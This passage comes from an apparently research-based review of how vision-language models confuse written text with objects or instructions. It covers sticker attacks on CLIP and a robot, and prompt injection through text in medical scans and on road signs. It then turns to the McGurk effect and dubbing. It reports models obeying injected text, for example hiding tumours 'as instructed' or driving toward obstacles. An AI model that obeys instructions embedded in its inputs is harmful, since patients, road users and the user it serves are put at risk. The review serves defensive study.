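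The largest single gain was 46.9 points, for one model on the sticky-note photographs. The lead over Dyslexify is less certain than it appears in the table, because Liu and colleagues ran Dyslexify themselves. The scores that Hufe and colleagues originally reported for Dyslexify average 68.5% on RTA-100 and 70.7% on the sticky-note photographs. The main comparison also leaves out blurring, the defence that had beaten Dyslexify.

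The on-demand version is more useful. The always-on version lowered the largest model's score on ordinary pictures by 3.3 points, while the on-demand version lowered it by 0.4. In principle, the on-demand version changes the model's behaviour only when a picture contains writing. It would still interfere with reading that writing, and Liu and colleagues did not measure by how much.

Switching off almost any part of a network can change its answers, so the study also tested 20 random sets of heads from the same late layers in each model. The average change under attack for these random sets ranged from a loss of 5.1 points in one model to a gain of 7.9 in another. Switching off the chosen heads worked better than switching off the best random set in every model, but by only 0.2 points in the largest model.

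The heads appear to respond to writing in general. The team replaced real words with scrambled letter shapes and used a second scoring method, based on how strongly patches with text drive a head's features. It ranked the heads in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.98 in the smallest model and 0.79 in a larger one. Changing the wording or font would therefore probably not get around the defence, but the team warns that heavily warped or very faint text might.

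### Sticky notes and 99 models

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest measurement of the problem. Nine people photographed everyday objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated word, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". The set has 1,162 photographs, 660 kinds of object and 206 words or phrases. The team made a second version of every photograph by painting over the word in the colour of the note, and a third by typing the word back onto the painted-over note.

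In one test, 99 CLIP-type models had to choose between the name of an object and the word on a note stuck to it. Handwritten words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points, and typed words by 36. Random guessing would be right half the time, but the accuracy of ViT-L-14-336, one of OpenAI's original CLIP models, fell from 99.2% to 33.9%. It chose the written word about twice as often as the object. The error rate could be lower in ordinary use, where the word on the note might not be among the options.

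Models with the same design scored between 68% and 92% on the handwritten notes, depending on their training data. One trained on a large unfiltered pool of pictures and captions scored 88.7%, while another trained only on the pairs from that pool that OpenAI's CLIP had rated as good matches scored 71.2%. CLIP is likely to give a high rating to a picture with its own caption written on it, which may be how the weakness passes to models trained on the data it filters.

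An earlier version of the paper, *SCAM* (2025), lists the results for every model. The models trained on the fewest pictures were no less accurate when the notes had words on them. In one group, accuracy was 88% to 91% with blank notes and 90% to 91% with words. These models had probably not learned to read well enough for the words to matter. The average accuracy of all the models fell as the notes took up more of the picture, which is consistent with the invented apple example.

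Westerhoff and colleagues put the same choice to models that answer in text:

| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
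| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

All the LLaVA models use the OpenAI encoder that scored 33.9% on its own. The 34B version still got 84.9%, so the encoder's patches must contain enough information about the object for a better language model to use. Size alone does not explain the results, since Gemma 3 12B did worse than the 4B, and Llama 3.2 Vision did worse than the much smaller LLaVA 34B.

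The best models in the table, which date from 2024 and 2025, still made errors that they did not make with a blank note. The newest is Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, and neither Westerhoff and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested a model released in 2026. GPT-4o lost under 3 points, so it is plausible that the leading models of late 2026 rarely fail on photographs this simple. That result is weaker evidence about small models that run on a phone or inside a robot.

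Liu and colleagues also looked for word-carrying heads in three families of conversational models from 2025. Switching them off improved accuracy by only about one point in Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL, and made no difference in InternVL3.5. In Gemma, switching off random heads worked about as well, except on the hardest questions. The defence that works for CLIP has so far done little for these models.

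### A robot that fetches the sticker

Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, studied what happens when a robot acts on such an error. In a simulated home, a robot had to find an object such as a cup or a bottle, pick it up and carry it to a given place. An attacker had put a sticker with the object's name on a table, a chair or the floor along the robot's expected route, so that the robot would come across it before the real object.

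The robot's original software used an object detector called DETIC. Iranmanesh and Liu consider DETIC immune to this attack, so they added CLIP. DETIC outlined each object, and CLIP compared the cropped image with the name of the target. If the highest score reached about 0.28, the software marked that object as the target on a three-dimensional map of the home. Without stickers, real targets scored 0.28 to 0.30 and other objects 0.17 to 0.25. A sticker with the target's name scored in the same range as the target, so no threshold could exclude the sticker and keep the target.

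Even without stickers, the robot completed only 10 of 1,199 tasks. In another 49, it failed only at the last step, putting the object down. Iranmanesh and Liu ran the attack on these 59 tasks, because in the others they could not have told whether the sticker caused a failure. The robot took the wrong item in 40 of the 59, or 68%. In the other 19, it behaved as it had without the sticker.

In 37 of the 40 failures, the robot picked up the sticker. In the other three, it picked up a knife in front of the sticker, because CLIP had scored a crop that contained both and the software assigned the result to the knife. Adding speech to a robot's input can also change which task it chooses, but in these failures only the object was wrong.

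The errors lasted because the robot stored labels in its map. It sometimes registered a sticker, explored elsewhere for several seconds, and then came back to pick it up without checking the label again.

The 68% shows that one wrong classification can pass uncorrected through mapping, planning and grasping, but it is not an estimate of how often household robots would fail. The researchers had installed the vulnerable component themselves and placed the stickers where the robot would see them clearly. They also fooled EmbCLIP, an existing CLIP-based robot, but it only navigates. And the simulator let the robot pick up anything close enough, while a real gripper might not manage to lift a flat sticker.

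Iranmanesh and Liu propose three defences but did not test any of them. The software could require several views of an object before it stores a label, treat any crop with printed text as suspect, or run the classifier again just before the robot grasps an object. Running the classifier again may not help much, because the sticker was still in view when the robot reached for the object, and the same classifier would probably make the same mistake. Requiring several views would not stop a sticker that is legible from several angles. Looking for text addresses the cause more directly, but many household objects have genuine labels, so the robot would need another way to confirm what they are.

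### Does the word become the object's identity?

In the apple photograph, the word "iPod" belongs to the paper label. CLIP made a binding error if it treated the word as the fruit's name. But it would give the same answer without connecting the two if the written word matched the caption "iPod" better than the fruit matched "apple". That would be closer to modality dominance, although both kinds of evidence come from the same image.

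For CLIP, most of the evidence supports the second explanation, that the word outweighs the object without changing how the model represents it. The object can still be recovered from the summary token, and blocking the attention heads that carry the word often restores the right answer. The attack also works when the note lies beside the object, as in Westerhoff and colleagues' photographs, or when the word is placed randomly in the picture.

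Soon after OpenAI published the apple photograph, other people found that CLIP made far fewer such errors when the captions mentioned the piece of paper. This suggests that the picture's vector represents both the apple and the writing, but it does not show that CLIP can tell which is the object and which is the label. CLIP is poor at distinguishing captions that use the same words in a different arrangement, such as "an apple with a label saying iPod" and "an iPod with a label saying apple".

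The robot's errors with the three knives look more like binding errors, because a word on a sticker determined how a different object was identified. But CLIP gave a single score to the whole crop and did not assign the word to the knife. The surrounding software made that assignment by treating the crop's score as a fact about the object in the foreground. A system can therefore make a binding error even if the model inside it has only given written text more weight than visual appearance.

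Errors in conversational models are harder to diagnose. These models keep the image patches separate, so they could represent the word as something written on a note. When a small LLaVA model answers "taxi", it may have taken the word as the clock's name, or it may just give written words too much weight. Some weight is reasonable because most labels are true. If two identical jars of white crystals are labelled "salt" and "sugar", the labels are the best evidence of what's inside. But a model shouldn't trust a label when the object is plainly something else.

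A picture with two objects could distinguish between these explanations. Suppose a clock with a "taxi" note stuck to it stands beside a mug, and a researcher asks the model to identify each object. If the model has joined the word to the clock, it should call the clock a taxi much more often than it calls the mug one. If the model simply favors text over the appearance of objects, it should make the mistake about equally often for both. The researcher would also need to move the note to the mug, in case one object is harder for the model to recognize, and repeat the questions with a blank note.

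## Instructions written inside medical images and on road signs

Text in a picture can mislabel an object, and it can also contain instructions for a model. In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in material that a user gives to a model, and the model follows them. This is the plainest form of source confusion, because the model usually reads the words correctly but is wrong about who they came from.

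These models can easily treat text in a photograph as an instruction because that text and the user's request reach the language model as tokens in one sequence. Developers add markers that show where a picture begins or whose turn it is to speak, then train the model to follow instructions in some parts of the sequence and use others only as information. This training is the only thing that keeps a sentence in the photograph from steering the answer as the request does.

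Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well such markers work in four text-only models. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for different roles, such as a user's message or material fetched by a tool, and trained a linear classifier to recognize the role from the model's internal states. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. But when they marked real users' messages as tool material, the classifier still gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the messages came from the user. The models' internal representation of who was speaking therefore depended mainly on how the text sounded.

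This affected how often attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent obey a command on a web page, the success rate was 2% when the model's internal representation of the command was least like that of the user's words, and 70% when it was most like it. Ye and colleagues did not test words inside pictures, so we can only infer that the same thing happens there.

### Tumours reported as healthy tissue

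*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) used images from 18 patients with confirmed and clearly visible cancers. The set included three each of CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy images and stained tissue samples. Four models from 2024 had to describe each image and fill in a template. A fifth, Gemini 1.5, was excluded because its safeguards blocked radiology images.

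In 594 attacks, an added instruction told the model to report the organ as healthy. It appeared in the typed prompt, in the image itself, or in another image shown just before. Some versions were hard for a person to notice. The last column of the table estimates how many of the lesions that a model would otherwise have reported disappeared from its answers:

| Model | Lesions missed, no attack | Lesions missed, with attack | Share of reportable lesions lost |
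|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 86% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 86% |

These figures pool all the attacks, including those in the typed prompt. A model cannot distinguish an instruction that someone else added to the prompt from the user's own, so obeying it is little evidence of how the model handles images. But the instruction also worked in most cases when it was inside the image, except with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was less effective in a preceding image.

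Some replies stated that the model had ignored the pathologies "as instructed", and Clusmann and colleagues counted these as harmless. Such replies suggest that the model had detected the lesion and treated the text as an instruction. The text's legibility also mattered, at least for Claude 3 Opus, which missed 69% of lesions when the text had high contrast and 14% when it had low contrast.

As a defence, the team also tried reminding the models to behave ethically. This cut successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, but did not protect the other three models. A second copy of the model, which checked the first one's answer and looked for malicious content, did not protect them either. It read the same image and could be misled in the same way.

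All four models are now out of date. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), a partly overlapping team, tested somewhat newer ones on 100 video clips of surgery and endoscopy. The eight tasks included detecting bleeding, polyps and surgical sponges. When false text stayed on screen throughout, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 65% to 24% for o4-mini-high and from 70% to 16% for Qwen 2.5-VL. Text that appeared only near the start lowered accuracy less, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored 71%. Its responses sometimes included a warning that the text did not match the video.

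In the bleeding test, the text was a false finding ("No bleeding detected"), not an order, so a model could believe it and go wrong without mistaking who wrote it. Zhang and colleagues also had the models assess the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before deciding whether there was bleeding. With no attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro got all four right every time, but with the false text on screen it scored between 73% and 90%. The team concludes that the text corrupts perception rather than merely overriding the final decision. If so, source confusion can't be the whole explanation, because a model that saw the blood and then obeyed the text would have described the blood correctly. However, a model's written steps are not a direct record of what it perceived, and it may have accepted the false finding first and then written steps to match.

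### Signs aimed at drones, cars and smart glasses

A model that controls a vehicle can turn the same mistake into a movement. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested GPT-4o and a small open model, InternVL2.5 8B, on three tasks. A drone had to choose a safe rooftop for an emergency landing, a car had to decide what to do at a crossing with pedestrians, and another drone had to find a particular police car. The team designed signs using one set of images and then tested them on new ones. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer:

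| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Finding the police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

In the driving task, InternVL often gave the attacker's answer even when there was no sign, so adding one raised the rate of that answer by only 18 percentage points. The tasks also involve different errors. The police-car attack put a false label on a decoy, much like the sticker on the apple. The landing sign carried a false statement about a roof, and only the driving signs contained instructions.

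Burbano and colleagues then printed signs for a small robotic car whose path was blocked by another vehicle. Without a sign, GPT-4o told the car to proceed 4.3% of the time. The rate rose to 87.8% with a sign on the other vehicle and 92.5% with one nearby. In one explanation, GPT-4o identified the obstacle, read the sign, noted that moving forward could cause a collision, and then said the sign suggested it was safe to proceed.

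*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, also from 2024, on answering questions, planning and navigation in simulated streets and buildings. The attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time in most cases and up to 98%, although Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the signs only 16% to 35% of the time. On a real ground vehicle, the attacks succeeded 80% to 98% of the time across six models.

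An attack counted as successful if the attacker's chosen word appeared in the reply, so a reply that quoted the sign but refused to follow it would count as a success. This matters less on the real vehicle, where the model had to choose from a short list of movements.

The real-world success rates also depended heavily on the camera's distance and viewing angle. They were 81% to 99% at one metre and 5% to 36% at five metres. Ling and colleagues describe the attack as highly robust to viewing angle, but at 60 degrees it worked only 3% to 31% of the time. A vehicle usually gets closer to a sign as it moves, so the attack's failure at a distance offers limited protection.

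More recent models still make these mistakes. *Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on six tasks, using over 200 photographs taken with Meta smart glasses. In one task, the wearer asks whether the way ahead is safe, and text near stairs says the ground is flat. In bright photographs taken within two metres, this attack succeeded every time with Qwen3-VL-235B, 62% of the time with GPT-4o and 23% with Claude Haiku 4.5. It never succeeded with Gemini 3 Flash, but that model gave false directions to an exit in 54% of cases. Most of the rates are multiples of 1/26, so there were probably only about 26 photographs per task.

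Larger models were often easier to mislead. The 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL gave the false safety answer 19% of the time and the 72B version 100%. A model that reads small text and follows instructions well can also follow the wrong instructions. But size isn't the only factor, since the Claude models generally did better than the large Qwen and Gemini models.

### How readable the words are

Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, measured the effect of legibility more precisely. They turned 1,000 harmful requests into pictures of text at 12 font sizes, and blurred or rotated some of them. Each picture came with a typed request to follow its instructions. Because the user had authorized those instructions, a model that complied was not confused about their source. The experiment shows when a model can read and act on words in a picture, which is also necessary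 for source confusion to occur.

This is how often the models complied:

| Form of the request | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |
| Picture, 20-pixel font | 6.0% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 43.4% |
| Picture, 6-pixel font | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| 20-pixel font, heavy blur | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |
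| 20-pixel font, rotated 30° | 6.1% | 8.3% | 37.7% | 24.9% |

Compliance rose quickly up to a font size of 10 to 12 pixels and then levelled off. Rotating the text roughly halved compliance for every model except GPT-4o. Ling and colleagues also found that success fell when they rotated text by 45 degrees in simulation, though people could still read it perfectly.

Balakrishnan and colleagues compared these rates with a measure of how similar a picture of some text is to the text itself. They used separate models that, like CLIP, place pictures and text in one space, and calculated the distance between the two vectors:

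*d = ‖ image vector / its length − text vector / its length ‖*

The vectors for a picture and its text both have length 1, so the distance *d* between them is given by *d² = 2 − 2 cos θ*, where θ is the angle between them. With one of these embedding models, the average distance fell from 1.265 at a font size of 6 pixels to 1.090 at 28, so the cosine similarity rose from 0.20 to 0.41. The models complied more often when the picture was closer to its text, with correlations between distance and compliance ranging from −0.71 to −0.93 across the 12 font sizes.

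Legibility probably explains most of this. Above 12 pixels, the distance kept falling while compliance hardly changed. The distance also failed to predict which kinds of request would work. The group of requests whose pictures were closest to their typed versions never succeeded against GPT-4o, while a more distant group succeeded 38% of the time. The distance is therefore useful for estimating whether the model can read the words, but not how readily it will follow them.

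### Believing text more than pictures

Models may be easier to mislead with written words because they tend to trust text over what they see. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, gave ten models a picture, a question and a typed description that was sometimes wrong. They considered only cases where a model gave one answer from the picture alone and a different one from the text alone, and calculated:

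*text preference = answers matching the text / (answers matching the text + answers matching the picture)*

When everyday photographs came with wrong descriptions, text preference was 10% for Claude Sonnet, 27% for GPT-4o and 86% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B. LLaVA's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 28.7%, even with a warning in the prompt that the text might be wrong. Instructions made little difference. Qwen2-VL-7B's text preference was 16.8% when the team told it to focus on the text and 14.2% when they told it to focus on the picture. Further training on examples with added text worked better. Deng and colleagues suspect the bias arises because these models learn from far more plain text than combined text and images.

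The two strongest models in that test did fairly well, but newer ones failed badly on a medical version. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) asked models whether chest X-rays were normal. With the right patient's clinical text, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were both correct 83% of the time. When the text came from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, their accuracy fell to 18% and 17%. Swapping the X-ray instead lowered accuracy by only one percentage point.

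These are almost exactly the results we would expect if the models ignored the X-ray. If a model uses only the text and is right 83% of the time when the text matches the X-ray, it will be right 17% of the time when the text points to the opposite answer. Relying on the text was not unreasonable, since both models scored 83% from the text alone and only 67% or 68% from the X-ray alone. But it left them with no protection against a report filed under the wrong patient, which is a binding error someone made before the model received the input.

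*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports that models encode the visual information in a picture even when their answers follow expectations from language. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, studied similar errors with a picture of women playing soccer and men playing volleyball. Asked to complete a sentence about the women, a model might write "volleyball", the more likely word for a beach scene. In cases like this, four small models confirmed the correct pairings 74% to 89% of the time, which Fang and colleagues take as evidence that language overrides what the models have recognized. But the models correctly rejected the false pairings only 16% to 30% of the time, so it is unclear whether they had recognized who was playing which sport.

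These are cases of modality dominance rather than source confusion, because the text contains claims and no instructions. The two can combine, though, since a model that readily accepts text as true is less likely to reject a sign that says the stairs are flat.

### Is this a failure of authority?

Many of these errors are arguably not binding errors. GPT-4o correctly reported that the instruction was on a sign attached to the other vehicle, so it joined the words to the right object but gave them too much authority. Ignoring all text in a scene would not help, because a car should obey a genuine stop sign.

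The usual reply is that a model can't give the user's words more authority than a stranger's unless it tracks who said what. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, treat this as a binding problem in which the model must attach each piece of content to a source such as "image" or "caption". They gave 11 models a picture with a caption that described something else, and asked for the content of one or the other. The best models almost always reported from the right source.

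The team then removed or swapped the markers that identified the picture and the caption. Three of the best models could still report what was in the picture, but did little better than chance on the caption. They seem to recognize image content by its form, since a simple classifier could perfectly separate image tokens from text tokens before the language model processed them. They relied much more on the markers to identify the caption.

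Strong models can therefore track whether something came from a picture. But Hua and colleagues used pictures of scenes, so the results do not show whether models can still do this after turning writing in a picture into words. The fact that words came from a picture is also not enough to decide whether to follow them, since a photograph of the user's shopping list, a real road sign and an attacker's poster are all images. The decision also depends on who wrote the words and whether the user wants the model to follow them.

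The reply is right that a model needs a record of an instruction's source to judge its authority, but the model can still misjudge that authority when the record is correct. In the robotic car case, GPT-4o had much of that record and still made the wrong decision. The cancer images are less clear, because when a model ignores a tumour "as instructed", its output doesn't identify who gave the instruction. If the model names the user when asked, it has confused the source, whereas if it names the writing in the scan, it has misjudged that writing's authority.

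Li and colleagues built a filter that reads the text in a photograph, uses a language model to score how likely each piece is to be a malicious instruction, and blurs the high-scoring pieces. On the stairs task, it cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 15% for Qwen3-VL-235B and from 62% to 12% for GPT-4o. However, the scores depend on what the text says, not on who put it there, so the filter could blur a genuine sign that sends people to another exit or miss a false statement that does not read like an instruction.

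## A voice dubbed onto different lip movements

In 1976, the psychologists Harry McGurk and John MacDonald dubbed a voice saying "ba" onto film of a mouth saying "ga". Many people who watched it heard "da", a syllable that was in neither the sound nor the picture. This is called the McGurk effect, and it stops when viewers close their eyes. McGurk and MacDonald explained "da" as the best compromise, because it looks much like "ga" on the lips and shares some features of sound with "ba". With other pairs, people can hear the syllable the mouth is saying. According to *The unity hypothesis revisited*, people often hear "da" when a voice says "ba" and the mouth says "da".

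In this unusual kind of binding error, the viewer joins a voice to a mouth that did not produce it and then hears "da", a syllable that neither the voice nor the mouth produced. Treisman would have counted the "da" as a feature error, but a wrong binding caused it. Joining the two is sensible, since outside a laboratory a voice in time with a mouth's movements nearly always comes from that mouth.

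But the compromise explanation doesn't explain why people almost always hear "ga" when the voice says "ga" and the mouth says "ba", since "da" should be a compromise there too.

### One source or two?

Older models of how people combine their senses average the signals, giving more weight to the more precise sense. Ghosh and Butler (2026) point out in *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* that these models assume the signals come from the same source. The models therefore can't explain why sight and sound influence each other less when they are far apart in space or time.

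Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, added the missing step. In their model, the perceiver judges how likely it is that a flash and a tone have one cause, and merges the two or keeps them apart accordingly. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a common cause is

*P(one cause | readings) = p·L₁ / (p·L₁ + (1 − p)·L₂)*

Here *p* is the perceiver's prior probability of a common cause. *L₁* is the likelihood of this pair of readings if both came from one source, and *L₂* is the likelihood if they came from two unrelated sources.

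To calculate *L₁* and *L₂*, we need to know how readings arise. Sources lie along a horizontal line, usually near the centre, with a standard deviation σ_P. Vision and hearing each report a source's position with some random error, σ_V and σ_A. Visual readings therefore have a variance of *V = σ_V² + σ_P²* and auditory readings a variance of *A = σ_A² + σ_P²*. With two sources the readings are independent. With one source they tend to move together, and their covariance is σ_P². If the visual reading happens to be 0, dead centre, the ratio of the two likelihoods is

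*L₁/L₂ = √(VA/D) × exp[−½ x_A² (V/D − 1/A)], where D = VA − σ_P⁴*

and *x_A* is the auditory reading.

Suppose σ_V is 1, σ_A is 2 and σ_P is 10. Then *V* is 101, *A* is 104 and *D* is 504, so the ratio is 4.57 × exp(−0.0954 x_A²). An auditory reading of 1 gives a ratio of about 4.15. With equal prior odds, the probability of a common cause is then 4.15/5.15, or about 0.81. A reading of 8 gives a ratio and a probability of about 0.01. The two explanations are equally likely when the auditory reading is about 4.

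The last column of the table shows where the perceiver would place the sound, averaging the merged and separate estimates by their probabilities:

| Auditory reading | Prior for a common cause | Probability of a common cause | Estimated position of the sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 7.6 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 4.6 |

The readings in the last row are unchanged, but a strong expectation that sight and sound belong together raises the probability fifty-fold and moves the sound's estimated position almost halfway towards the flash. A model trained on videos whose soundtracks nearly always fit the picture might acquire a similar expectation. The example illustrates the logic of the problem and does not describe a network's internals. A network can favour one answer over another without anyone having written such a formula into it.

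### How well this describes people

Körding and colleagues tested the model on 19 people, who saw a flash and heard a tone at the same moment, each from one of five positions, and reported where each had been. With four adjustable numbers, the model accounted for 97% of the variation in their answers, while a model that always merged the flash and tone accounted for 56%. Vision was more precise than hearing (errors of about 2° against 9°), and the fitted prior probability that the flash and tone had a common cause was only 0.28.

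The model also explained an odd result from an earlier experiment in which people said on each trial whether the flash and the tone had one source. When they said two, they tended to place the sound too far from the flash. In the model, this happens without the flash repelling the sound, because people report two sources mainly on trials when random error has already moved the auditory reading away from the flash.

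"Judge first, then merge or separate" is a simplification. In the version that Körding and colleagues preferred, the perceiver averages over both possibilities, a shared cause and separate causes, without settling on one, as in the table. A perceiver could instead pick the likelier possibility every time, or choose between them at random in proportion to their probabilities. Chan, Stiles and colleagues (2025) compared these strategies in 20 people who counted flashes accompanied by beeps, in *Bayesian Causal Inference Accounts for Multisensory Filling-In at the Blind Spot*. No single strategy was the best fit for most of them.

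### From positions to syllables

*A Causal Inference Model Explains Perception of the McGurk Effect* (Magnotti and Beauchamp, 2017) applied the idea to speech. It replaced the line of positions with a map whose axes are how a syllable sounds and how it looks. "Da" lies between "ba" and "ga" on both axes, slightly nearer to "ba" in sound and to "ga" in appearance. The model calculates a merged point from the voice and the mouth, estimates the probability that one talker produced both, and averages the merged point with the sound alone. The result is the syllable closest to that average.

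They compared this with an otherwise identical model that always merged the two, and with the answers of 60 people:

| Heard | Seen | People | Model that weighs one talker against two | Model that always merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ba" | "ga" | 57% "ba", 40% "da" | 51% "ba", 49% "da" | over 99% "da" |
| "ga" | "ba" | 96% "ga" | 97% "ga" | over 99% "da" |

This fills the gap in the compromise explanation. A heard "ba" and a seen "ga" merge into a point close to a real "da", which a single talker could plausibly have produced. The reverse pair merges into a point that doesn't much resemble any one talker's speech, so the model relies on the sound. Over the six mismatched pairs, its predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.95, compared with 0.21 for the model that always merged. Magnotti and Beauchamp set the model's values by hand rather than fitting them to the answers, so overfitting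 is not a concern. However, the predictions do depend a good deal on where they placed "da", which they took from earlier studies of which syllables people confuse.

The account has more difficulty explaining why a man's voice dubbed onto a woman's face produces the effect just as strongly, even though viewers notice the mismatch and so know there are two talkers. Magnotti and Beauchamp give two possible explanations. One is that a viewer who puts the probability of one talker at 0.4 should report two talkers but still give the merged syllable 40% of the weight. The other is that good timing may outweigh the mismatch. *A causal inference explanation for enhancement of multisensory integration by co-articulation* describes timing as evidence for one talker, which grows with each further syllable that fits and competes with the syllables' evidence for two.

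Both answers are plausible, but until someone measures how much each cue counts, they also make it easy to explain away results that don't fit the theory. Either way, a perceiver can correctly report that a voice does not belong to a face and still mishear the voice because of the face. Asking a model whether sound and picture match would therefore not rule out the picture's influence on its transcript.

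### Neural networks that answer "da"

Networks trained to recognize speech from sound and lip movements also show something like the McGurk effect. In an early test, *Learning weakly supervised multimodal phoneme embeddings* (Chaabouni, Dunbar and colleagues, 2017) measured how well a small network could tell a heard "b" from a "d". It was right 93.0% of the time when the lips also formed "b" and 79.6% when they formed "g". When they formed "p", which looks the same as "b", it still scored 92.7%. The drop with "g" therefore came from how the lips looked rather than from the mismatch itself.

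In *Artificial Neural Networks Trained on Noisy Speech Exhibit the McGurk Effect*, Grasse and Tata (2024) studied how training affects this. They dubbed real words onto a mouth saying different ones. For example, "mail" dubbed onto a mouth saying "deal" can merge into "nail". A man and a woman recorded nine such combinations. For each dubbed clip, the researchers compared the network's internal vectors with those for genuine recordings of the heard, seen and merged words to see which were closest. They didn't train a classifier for this because it might have learned to merge the words itself.

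They tested three kinds of network, including AV-HuBERT, a 2022 model that learns from unlabelled video of people talking. Every network gave more merged answers and more answers that followed the lips when its training speech had background noise. Two of the three had seen only matching sound and lips in training, so nobody had taught them to merge mismatched ones. (AV-HuBERT's training does include mismatches, because it sometimes swaps in lips from another clip.)

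The weighted average suggests why noise matters. With a visual error of 1 and an auditory error of 2, the best merged estimate gives the picture 80% of the weight. If the auditory error doubles to 4, the picture's share rises to 94%. Training on noisy speech rewards a network for relying on lip movements, and these networks still relied on them when Grasse and Tata tested the networks on clean sound.

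That explanation fails at very high noise levels. When the team raised the noise in steps for one network, merged and lip-following answers increased until the background chatter was about three times as powerful as the speech. When the chatter was at least ten times as powerful, the network followed the voice in every case, although it could still identify about 95% of words when the voice and lips matched. An ideal perceiver would have relied on the lips even more. Grasse and Tata do not know why the network stopped using them.

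The comparison with clean training is also harder to interpret for one network, Deep AVSR, because it identified only 68.5% of matched words after clean training and 83.3% after noisy training. Some of the change in its answers may just reflect better word recognition overall.

All the networks merged the words less often than the 14 people who took the same test, and they followed the lips more often. But people also chose the merged word more often than any network when there was no picture, so some of their "nail" answers may have come from the sound alone.

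A more recent comparison points the other way. Portillo López (2026), in *Artificial Rigidities vs. Biological Noise*, gave AV-HuBERT 25 clips of Spanish speakers with a heard "ba" and a seen "ga", and showed one clip each to 44 people:

| Answer | AV-HuBERT | People |
|---|---|---|
| "da" (merged) | 17 of 25 (68%) | 21 of 44 (48%) |
| "ba" (heard) | 8 of 25 (32%) | 14 of 44 (32%) |
| "ga" (seen) | 0 | 6 of 44 (14%) |
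| "pa" | 0 | 3 of 44 (7%) |

When the sound matched the lips, the network answered "ba" 24 times out of 25, so "da" is not its default. On the mismatched clips, it gave the wrong answer, "da", an average probability of 82%, so a user who relied on its confidence to flag doubtful words would have had no warning.

Portillo López concludes that the network has a human-like resistance to misleading lips but merges sound and lip movements more rigidly than people do. The samples are too small to support either claim. The 95% interval for the difference in "da" answers runs from about −3 to 44 percentage points, so there may be no difference. The match at 32% could also be luck, since the true rates could differ by more than 20 points in either direction. The study specifically tracked the network's probabilities for "ba", "da" and "ga", which may partly explain why it never recorded a "pa".

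The studies show that networks can merge a voice and mismatched lip movements into a third sound, and that training changes how often they do it. They don't settle whether networks do this more than people. Grasse and Tata used English words and compared internal vectors, while Portillo López used Spanish syllables and the network's output, and either difference could account for the opposite results. Neither study shows that a network estimates the probability of a common cause. A network that always merged the two inputs, giving more weight to the clearer one, could produce many of the same answers. The reverse pair, a heard "ga" with a seen "ba", would be a better test because the always-merging model fails so badly on it, but neither study included it.

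Engineers can also write the calculation into a system. *Perception-Inspired Bayesian Causal Fusion for Audiovisual Source Localization* (2026) describes a program that estimates where a sound is coming from. It calculates the probability that the sound and something in the picture have the same cause, and uses that probability to set how much the picture influences the estimate.

### Redrawing the mouth

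In all these experiments, the original mouth movements stay in the picture, so anyone who looks closely can detect the dub. Visual dubbing removes that evidence by redrawing the speaker's mouth to match a new speech track, leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. Film companies can use it for translation, but anyone can also use it to make a person appear to say something they never said.

Training such a program is difficult because there is hardly any footage of a person saying two different things with exactly the same pose, movement and lighting. Many systems therefore learn by rebuilding a video from its own soundtrack. This teaches them to reproduce the original mouth movements, which are wrong once the speech changes. *VidDub* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by replacing the speech in 30% of the training clips with somebody else's. For those clips, it uses a separate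 network to check whether the redrawn mouth fits the new sound, instead of comparing it with the original mouth.

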